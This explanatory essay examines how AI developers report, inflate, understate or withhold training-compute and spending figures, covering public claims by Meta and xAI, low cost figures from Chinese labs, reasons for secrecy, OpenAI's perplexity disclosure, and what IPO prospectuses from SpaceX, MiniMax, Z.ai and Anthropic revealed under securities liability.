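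Zuckerberg repeated the pitch to shareholders at the end of the month. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said new recruits would have "unparalleled compute" and described a cluster called Prometheus, which Meta expected to be the first in the world above one gigawatt. By promising recruits compute, he assured researchers that they would have chips and also showed investors how the capital spending was helping Meta hire.

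The claim was probably not true of total compute by the end of that year. Epoch AI's central estimate gives Meta's lab 996,000 H100-equivalents, fourth among the five leading developers, although the range of 606,000 to 1.64 million overlaps with the others. Meta as a whole owned far more, but it used a large share to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI also forecast that three other sites would pass one gigawatt before Prometheus did.

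The claim about compute per researcher is harder to dismiss, because a lab with a small team can have the most chips per researcher without having the most chips overall. If a lab sets aside 500,000 chips for research, a core team of 100 has 5,000 each, while a staff of 2,000 has 250 each. Zuckerberg didn't say whom he counted as a researcher or whether he included the chips for full-sized training runs. Epoch AI considers the claim too vague to use for estimating the lab's total. SemiAnalysis agreed with its general direction in July 2025, writing that Meta was going from "GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich" per researcher.

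Recruits can check a lab's claims about compute better than most audiences can. They can ask for a specific allocation before signing, and within a few weeks of joining they know how long they have to wait for chips. A lab that promised too much would risk losing people it had just paid heavily to hire, and they would tell their friends at other labs. This gives Meta a reason to keep its private offers accurate, though its public slogan can stay vague.

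### How large was Colossus, and how much did it train?

In July 2024 Musk announced that xAI's Memphis cluster had started work, with up to 100,000 H100s on a single network, and called it "the most powerful AI training cluster in the world", Data Center Dynamics reported. Tom's Hardware put the site's power at 43 megawatts at the time, enough for about 32,000 of the chips, while running all 100,000 would have taken around 155 megawatts. Musk hadn't claimed that every chip was running, but many readers must have assumed so.

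The claim came true fairly soon. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 chips to September 2024. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), published for SemiAnalysis, reports that the site later grew to roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips, which matches xAI's own totals. With Colossus 1, then, Musk exaggerated the date more than the size.

He went further about the second site, writing on 17 January 2026 that Colossus 2 was operational and calling it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI estimated from satellite images taken four days earlier that the site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30%, which would bring the whole facility to around 310 megawatts. 3DTested, also using satellite images, reported 350 megawatts of cooling and concluded that the site was nowhere near a gigawatt.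 SpaceX's stock-market filing later gave about 1.0 gigawatt for both sites together.

Musk wrote of a gigawatt training cluster that was operational, and in that sense the claim seems to have been too high by a factor of three or four. A company might instead describe a site by the power it can generate, or by what it will use when finished. Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, put the generating equipment at Colossus 2 at about 1,300 megawatts by mid-2026. Musk's claim is the best-supported overstatement among these cases, but it concerns capacity and doesn't show that xAI overstated the compute it used to train any model.

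For its models, xAI gave multiples instead of totals. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it claimed to have used ten times the compute of earlier leading models, and Musk had earlier given the same multiple relative to Grok 2. The chip counts make the Grok 2 comparison plausible. Grok 2 was trained on around 15,000 H100s according to Fortune (2024), or 20,000 according to Epoch AI. Colossus had at least 100,000 when xAI was training Grok 3, five to seven times as many. At the same utilisation, a training run one and a half to two times as long would account for the rest of the tenfold increase.

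Musk's figure for Grok 4 is more doubtful. At the model's launch in July 2025, he said that it had received a hundred times as much training as Grok 2. He seems to have multiplied two tenfold increases in different things: from Grok 2 to Grok 3 in pre-training, and from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

Multiplying the two tenfold increases doesn't give the growth in total compute. If Grok 2 took 1 unit of compute, Grok 3 took 10 units for pre-training, plus an assumed 1 unit for reinforcement learning. If Grok 4 kept pre-training at 10 units and raised reinforcement learning to 10, its total would be 20 units, not 100. This is consistent with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 17 times its figure for Grok 2.

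If Musk meant total training compute, he overstated it about fivefold. But he was speaking in a live broadcast and may have used "training" loosely. xAI also hasn't published a FLOP total, and Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on xAI's own statements. The evidence supports calling the comparison misleading, but it doesn't establish that anyone knowingly gave a false figure.

### Boasting about how little a model needed

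A developer that can't match its rivals' computing capacity can use a low figure to suggest skill. If two models perform equally well and one took a tenth of the compute, its developer probably has better methods, and investors may expect it to do more with the next billion dollars. Customers may expect lower prices. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure made this kind of claim famous, and other developers have made similar claims or had others make them on their behalf.

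MiniMax's technical report for MiniMax-M1, published in June 2025, gave a rental cost of about $535,000 for three weeks on 512 H800s. The arithmetic works, since that is some 258,000 chip-hours at about $2.07 each. But the cost covers only reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. MiniMax had started from an existing model with 45.9 billion active parameters and first trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the reinforcement learning took at most about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. So the $535,000 leaves out at least five-sixths of the compute used to turn the old model into M1, as well as everything that went into the old model. MiniMax stated plainly which stage it was pricing, and people who repeated the number as the cost of M1 were wrong.

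Moonshot's best-known figure comes from a November 2025 CNBC report, in which an unnamed source said Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train. When users asked about it in an online question session, Moonshot replied that the number wasn't official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments.

The number is believable for one training run. Moonshot had reported that Kimi K2, the underlying model, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. On H800s at 35% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $4.8 million. The source may have been describing that run, or someone may have done the same calculation. Either way, Moonshot declined to confirm a flattering figure, perhaps because it didn't want investors to think it needed only a few million dollars.

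Even Meta, which has plenty of compute, has advertised needing less of it. When it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its superintelligence lab, in April 2026, it said it could now match the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. It based this claim on a series of small models, which it used to project how much compute its new methods would need to reach a given level.

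Meta claims that its new methods would reach Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the compute. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens, so its run took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the new methods would need under 2.2 × 10^23. A careless reader could conclude that Muse Spark itself took that little. But Muse Spark is a better model than Maverick, and Meta could have used ten or a hundred times as much compute on it without contradicting the announcement.

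The baseline is also uncertain. Maverick learned partly from the outputs of Behemoth, a far larger model, but its figure of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP leaves out Behemoth's training. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether Meta's ratio understates the saving because the new methods need no such teacher model, or overstates it because they rely on one that Meta didn't count.

### How a company can boast of both

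Investors favor large capacity when they think a chip shortage is limiting sales, and low spending when they fear that chips will sit idle. Recruits look for a lot of research compute per person. They have no reason to mind a final training run that uses little compute, since it leaves more chips for their experiments. A low training cost appeals mainly to customers, investors focused on profits, and journalists who like an underdog story.

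A company can please different audiences with true statements because its total computing capacity is very different from the compute used in one training run. Suppose a developer with 1.7 million H100s, about OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting chips for that run at $2 an hour each would cost about $70 million at 40% utilisation, a modest sum for a leading model. If the developer could use its whole fleet, the run would take 21 hours. It can tell investors about the fleet and customers about the $70 million, but neither group could work out from those figures how much it spent on experiments outside that run.

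## What can a rival learn from a compute figure, and does that justify secrecy?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report of about 100 pages that left out the model's training compute, along with its size, hardware and training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason for now, though he expected safety to matter more later.

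Developers had been more open before that. In 2020 OpenAI listed GPT-3's training compute in an appendix to its paper. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, then its largest language model, reported 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, so anyone could work out that training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It even reported that Google's chips ran at 46% utilisation. But when Google released PaLM 2, two months after GPT-4, it withheld the model's size.

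The GPT-4 report includes a graph of how prediction error fell as OpenAI trained models with more compute. The graph sets GPT-4's compute at 1 and gives each smaller model's compute as a fraction of that. Readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute any point represented, so OpenAI apparently cared most about keeping the absolute amount secret.

### What a rival could work out

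Alder, the fictional developer, used 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its final training run. If it published that figure, a rival could divide it by 6 to get the product of the model's active parameters and training tokens, about 1.4 × 10^24, but many combinations of the two would give that product.

| Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | 27 trillion |
| 100 billion | 14 trillion |
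| 200 billion | 6.8 trillion |
| 260 billion | 5.3 trillion |

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the last row. But many developers now train smaller models on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run, so the rival can't assume that Alder chose the last row.

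Alder's price and speed are more helpful, because bigger models tend to cost more and answer more slowly. If the rival sells a 100-billion-parameter model at a similar price and speed, it might guess that Alder's has 70 to 150 billion. The compute figure then implies 9 to 20 trillion training tokens. Without that figure, the rival could still roughly estimate the model's size, but not how much text Alder had used.

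Even this range depends on guesses. If a third of the compute went to reinforcement learning, the range drops to 6 to 13 trillion tokens. Alder might also have trained on the same 5 trillion tokens three times. And if the model is a mixture-of-experts, the rival can't work out its total parameter count. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a model with 35 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion. The rival also learns nothing about which text Alder chose or how it cleaned it, which is probably what the rival would most like to know.

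The inference can be hard for a real model even with more information. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. In the model card, OpenAI described their architecture in detail but gave the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens". It also said that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which at 40% utilisation is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. With the model's 5.1 billion active parameters, the formula implies almost 100 trillion tokens, nearly three times the 36 trillion in the European Commission's example. Either the chips ran at much lower utilisation, or OpenAI spent much of the time on something other than pre-training, such as reinforcement learning. An outsider can't tell which, despite knowing the model's size, the type of chip and the chip-hours.

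A rival can also compare compute with test scores. If it needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match Alder's model, it learns that Alder used about 40% of that. This could be valuable because it suggests that better methods exist, and the rival might move money from chips to research. But it still has to find the methods. Alder might have had cleaner data, a better design or a stronger model to learn from, or it might have tuned its model for those tests.

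Rivals could learn more about Alder's plans from the compute figures for several models in a row. If its next model were much better but took no more compute, rivals could guess that Alder had found better data or put more work into the later stages of training. If the compute jumped tenfold, they would know that Alder had a large new cluster, and they could estimate how soon it might train a bigger model.

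### How much do rivals know already?

Rivals can learn a lot without a published figure, because leading developers often hire from one another. An engineer who changes jobs can't lawfully take documents, but will remember roughly how many chips the last big run used and for how long.

Developers also buy computing from their competitors. Microsoft supplies OpenAI with computing and builds models that compete with OpenAI's. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which owns xAI, and from Google and Amazon, which train their own models. These suppliers know how many chips Anthropic rents from them and roughly how much power the chips use, although their contracts presumably restrict what they can do with that knowledge.

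Journalists and analysts find out about training runs too, including ones that developers never announce. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes the rumours about Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for 2024 but didn't release that year. Bloomberg reported that its timetable had slipped. SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished training it and was using it to generate data for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If SemiAnalysis was right, its report was much more useful to rivals than a FLOP total, because they could learn from it how Anthropic had made the smaller model so good. But a rival would have had to decide whom to believe, because the press also reported that leading developers were disappointed by their recent large runs, while SemiAnalysis insisted that this one had gone well.

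Estimates of a company's total computing are easier to get. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI gave investors its own estimate of Anthropic's capacity in its April 2026 memo. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* adds that the memo cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a shortage of compute might explain why Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected partners. OpenAI was evidently willing to draw conclusions about a competitor's products from rough figures.

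An official number would still help rivals by removing doubt. Epoch AI describes its estimates of developers' compute as "more tentative than our standard data work", and the top of its range for Meta's lab, for example, is almost three times the bottom. Secrecy therefore mostly keeps rivals from replacing a rough estimate with an exact figure. The exact figure matters most when a model is new and rivals are still deciding how to train their own.

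### Why do old figures stay secret?

Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold the training compute of an old model. When OpenAI published a new measurement of GPT-4 in November 2026, the model was more than three and a half years old and few rivals would have wanted to copy it, but OpenAI still gave no compute figure.

OpenAI may still be withholding GPT-4's compute figure because it would make other published information more useful. With it, a rival could put real amounts of compute on the graph in the 2023 report and see how well OpenAI's methods worked at every scale up to GPT-4. The rival could then compare those methods with its own from the same period. But this would tell it more about OpenAI's past methods than its current ones.

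Developers may also worry about lawsuits. If outsiders know a model's size, its compute lets them estimate how much text it trained on, which could interest authors and publishers who claim that the developer copied their work. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers became more secretive about training data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of that data, but in March 2026 the paper found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Smaller teams had published summaries, and four of the five summaries the paper assessed passed. However, this evidence is about secrecy over data rather than compute, and knowing how much text a model trained on doesn't show which books were copied.

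Fear of criticism over energy use seems an even less likely reason for secrecy, because a company with that fear would hide its computing capacity first, and OpenAI has volunteered that it had 1.9 gigawatts. At full power, that capacity would use about 16,600 gigawatt-hours in a year, more than 300 times the roughly 49 gigawatt-hours needed for a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for the run assumes 40% utilisation, which gives about 35 million H100-hours, and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling.

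Perhaps developers don't publish old compute figures mainly because nobody rewards them for doing so. Customers can try the current model, and investors care about the next one. Someone at the company would have to find the training logs, decide what to count and get a lawyer to approve the result. Under Verrecchia's disclosure cost model, even a small cost is enough to keep a developer silent if it gains nothing by disclosing.

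Competition therefore seems a fair reason to withhold a new model's compute figure for a year or two, but not permanently.

### What OpenAI published about its chips

In September 2026 OpenAI released unusually detailed figures on how it divided its chips among models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 7 August OpenAI had early evidence that its newest model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and had to move it into more secure computing environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

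OpenAI published the figures for the sake of transparency, which it thought the law should eventually require. It presented them as evidence that when a company restricts one model, computing stays valuable and moves to other uses.

A rival can get something from these percentages that isn't among them. If s is the share of chips that Astra-class models had before the restriction, then:

0.172 × (1 − s) = 0.85 × 0.592 × s

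This gives s ≈ 0.25, so Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restriction and about a tenth a week later. But OpenAI published only proportions, as it did with the graph in the GPT-4 report, and not the total number of chips. The percentages also cover only the workloads it analysed. A rival who guessed a total of 400,000 chips would put Astra's original allocation at about 100,000, while one who guessed 800,000 would put it at about 200,000.

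Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every leading developer log the chip-hours of each workload and publish how it divides them. In their example, research to make models more capable normally takes 66% of a company's compute, but 20% during a deliberate slowdown. They warn that companies under pressure could game the basic version of the scheme, and think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The published shares would show rivals a company's priorities but not the size of any training run.

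### Safety as a reason for secrecy

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists training compute among the internal data it saw. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which limited what the public could learn from the review. Anthropic's stated reason was much like the one OpenAI gave in 2023.

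Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

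The safety argument for secrecy is reasonable for a description of new methods. It is weaker for a FLOP total, which a competitor can't use as instructions, though it might encourage the competitor to look for better methods. Withholding the total can also protect profits, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or profit matters more to the company. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

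METR's review shows that a developer can let outsiders see its compute figures without revealing them to rivals. But the public then has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR itself thought its readers had to trust it more than was ideal.

### OpenAI publishes its prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published another measurement that developers normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, the versions before fine-tuning and other later training. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%.

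OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that started solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. OpenAI's Pachocki expected more major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in the post or in early coverage.

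Pachocki acknowledged that the numbers gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In 2023 OpenAI had cited safety as a reason to withhold technical details rather than publish them. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and set the standard that its competitors would have to follow.

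The series gave rivals some information about OpenAI's strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, and that pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, was less sure the graph could support such conclusions, because he was concerned that its shape might come from the way OpenAI took the measurements.

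Soon afterwards, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had access to the data and used the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suleyman called that access "a special case". He also warned that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

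Neither OpenAI's post nor Suleyman's statement included a FLOP figure. OpenAI attributed its rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, but didn't say how much compute.

That omission protects a good deal, because without the compute figure rivals can see that the model improved but can't tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute. If, with GPT-4's methods, every tenfold increase in compute lowered log-perplexity by 0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 1,000 times as much compute. If OpenAI then revealed that it had reached 0.76 with only 50 times as much, rivals would know that better methods had provided the remaining factor of 20.

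### Does publishing a secret prove it wasn't valuable?

Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, thought Anthropic should now publish its scores too. He argued that OpenAI's decision showed the information "can't be that commercially sensitive", and that the public interest in it clearly outweighed any commercial concern. He suspected that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's equivalent figures, though he said he had no inside knowledge.

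His inference is too quick, because a company may publish something valuable if it expects to gain more than it loses. Pachocki said the numbers would help competitors, and Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI gave up something of real value by releasing them. The Hindustan Times says leading developers usually treat such measurements as closely guarded trade secrets. Some companies may also have more to lose than others, as Anthropic would if its lead over rivals in methods were larger than OpenAI's.

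Still, OpenAI's decision counts against the strongest claims for secrecy, because it published scores for recent models as well as old ones and thought the risk was acceptable. Most rivals can't test their own models on OpenAI's private code, so they probably learned less from the scores than you'd expect from the word "secret". This doesn't apply to training compute, because a FLOP figure means the same thing whichever company publishes it, and any rival could compare it with its own.

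Mowshowitz suggested in thezvi that Anthropic stayed silent because it was worried about shareholder lawsuits as well as competitors. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December, during which companies have to be careful about new statements. Investors might also ask why the scores hadn't been in its listing documents.

On 5 December, Beijing time, before the quiet period ended, the Chinese newswire item *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (财联社, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic also said it had talked to OpenAI about the pace of AI development. It may have disclosed the compute figure to show that a limit based on compute alone would miss some of the most capable models.

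Rivals can learn little from Anthropic's statement that most of its models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, except that this is enough compute to train a leading model. They can't tell which models Anthropic means. They also learn almost nothing about how much text Anthropic used, because a model with 100 billion active parameters could train on 167 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26 FLOP.

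## What do developers disclose when a misleading statement carries liability?

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time has to publish a prospectus, a document describing its business, finances and risks. In the US, the prospectus is the main part of Form S-1, the registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company can't sell the shares until the registration takes effect, as The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains.

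Four companies that train large AI models went public in 2026. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January, SpaceX (which owns xAI) in June, and Anthropic in November. Their filings offer a rare chance to compare what developers tell investors, who can sue them over misleading statements, with what they tell everyone else.

### What investors can sue over

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for untrue statements of material fact in its registration statement, and for leaving out material facts that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they checked with reasonable care. Deliberate falsehood can be a crime. The SEC reviews the document but doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's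 *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the SEC hasn't "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a company that spends $9 billion on computing, a $1 million error in that total probably isn't material, while a $1 billion error almost certainly is.

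A misleading prospectus could cost a developer far more than a fine for breaking a rule on training compute. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If investors learned that a figure in the prospectus was false and the shares fell to $73 as a result, Anthropic could owe $10 a share, or $9.8 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

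However, Section 11 damages start from the offering price at most, so Anthropic would owe nothing under it for a fall from the opening price of $111.50 to $90. To recover that loss, buyers would have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, and prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

None of this requires a developer to publish the FLOP used to train a model. The SEC's rules require a company to describe its main risks, its most important contracts and any known trend likely to affect its results, and to report its research and development costs. If Alder, the fictional developer, went public, it could report what it spent on computing without mentioning the 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP of its final training run.

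Suppose Alder writes in its prospectus that it trained its model with 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fraction of what its competitors use. Investors might conclude that Alder's research is cheap, when its R&D that year used six times that much compute. The law treats a material half-truth like this as misleading, even though the number is correct. Selective disclosure is therefore much riskier in a prospectus than in an interview, but omitting an optional figure entirely is usually lawful.

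Claims about future computing capacity also carry more legal risk in an initial public offering. Since 1995, US law has protected listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that they label and qualify properly, but Congress excluded initial public offerings.

### How much R&D compute goes into the final run?

Hong Kong law also makes companies and their directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus. MiniMax and Z.ai reported what they had spent on R&D compute, which developers rarely do. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these totals to estimate how much of the spending went into the models the companies released.

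They had to work out the cost of the final runs themselves. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range if the developer hadn't published enough, and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax-M1 took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of additional pre-training. On H800 chips, that would have cost $2.5 million under the cheapest combination of these assumptions and $11.8 million under the most expensive, an uncertainty of almost a factor of five. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much this uncertainty affected the totals.

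They also allowed for the delay between paying for compute and releasing a model. For example, they compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. The OpenAI row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, not a prospectus.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
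| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages look more exact than they are. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is more than the central estimate of about $32 million for all of MiniMax's final runs combined. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs cuts the share to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes MiniMax's spending on Hailuo.

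Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers of computing. It also owns some hardware, so the true share for its final runs is probably a little below 12.3%. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make final runs more expensive and raise their share.

These figures are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. If final runs had 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

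Still, nothing in the uncertainty makes it likely that final runs took most of the money at any of the three companies. A developer that gives only the cost of its final run could therefore leave out three-quarters or more of what it spent on R&D compute. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.6 million it gave for V3 would correspond to somewhere between $25 million and $58 million of R&D compute. (This is only a rough guide, because the percentages describe a company's work over a year and the $5.6 million describes one model.)

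MiniMax's technical report put the cost of the last stage of M1's training at about $535,000, a figure that was widely repeated. That is less than 0.4% of the $141 million that its prospectus reported for a period that included M1. Both figures can be true, and the law didn't force MiniMax to correct the smaller one, but investors needed the larger one to understand the company's costs.

Denain and Wu also tested whether companies that trail the leaders spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

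### What SpaceX told investors about Colossus

In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed a gigawatt for Colossus 2 alone. In its S-1 that May, SpaceX gave 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives Colossus 1 a capacity of 300 megawatts, which would leave about 700 for Colossus 2. If SpaceX counted power the same way, the second site was still well short of a gigawatt after four more months of construction.

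The filing also counted 550 million users of X, the social network that SpaceX now owns, compared with an earlier claim of 600 million.

Both changes fit the idea that the risk of lawsuits discourages exaggeration. But X could have lost users or changed how it counts them, and the gigawatt claims come from very different documents, a short post by Musk and a prospectus that lawyers, accountants and bankers would have checked. They check partly because of liability, so it's hard to separate the effect of their checking from the effect of liability itself.

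Musk's post could also fall under the general anti-fraud rule, which can apply to what executives write on social media. In 2018 Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle an SEC case over his post that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The settlement evidently didn't make him cautious when posting about gigawatts, perhaps because xAI had no publicly traded shares whose buyers could sue.

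Investors could use SpaceX's capacity figure to learn roughly how much power the sites had, but not to check Musk's claim that Grok 4 received a hundred times as much training as Grok 2.

Anthropic's agreement to rent chips from SpaceX became public through SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's own, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. SpaceX had good reason to describe a customer that would bring in $15 billion a year. A developer that rents chips from a supplier can therefore lose control of what the public knows about it when that supplier goes public.

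### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year and $2.38 billion in cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracted the cost of revenue and up to $640 million for free users, and estimated that the remaining $5.93 billion or more paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

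Outsiders can't get closer than that estimate. Anthropic described its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and didn't publish how it was split among training, research and serving customers. It also didn't give its capacity in gigawatts or break it down by type of chip. Neither Tom's Hardware nor National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which went through the filings for missing figures, mentions a FLOP total for any model. The prospectus may still contain one, but such a figure would have been news.

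Anthropic's spending reveals little about individual models. If it put 10% to 23% of the $5.93 billion into final runs, roughly the range for the three companies above, it spent about $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion on them in six months. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $140 million on H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, so the money would pay for four to ten runs of that size or one run four to ten times as large. Anthropic later said it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests several smaller runs but doesn't rule out a very large one.

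The contracts are much more specific, and Anthropic explained how firm each one was. These are some of the largest, with AMD's for comparison:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
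| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Only after a serious breach by AMD, but the contract fixes no amount |

The SpaceX contract is the second-largest in the table, but if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it might pay the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month for only about half a year. Public announcements of future capacity usually leave out this kind of detail, and a press release could have presented everything in the table as one enormous building programme.

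Anthropic also disclosed a decline that a company advertising its efficiency would have been tempted to leave out. Its revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter but only 1.72 times in the third. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

### Was the blank total an attempt to hide it?

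The first public version of the S-1 didn't give a total for Anthropic's commitments. Journalists estimated it from the contracts and got very different answers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave $542 billion to $567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cited a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion.

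On 2 November, Anthropic filled in the total as $895.4 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion that it might pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. An amendment on 10 November raised the main figure to $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

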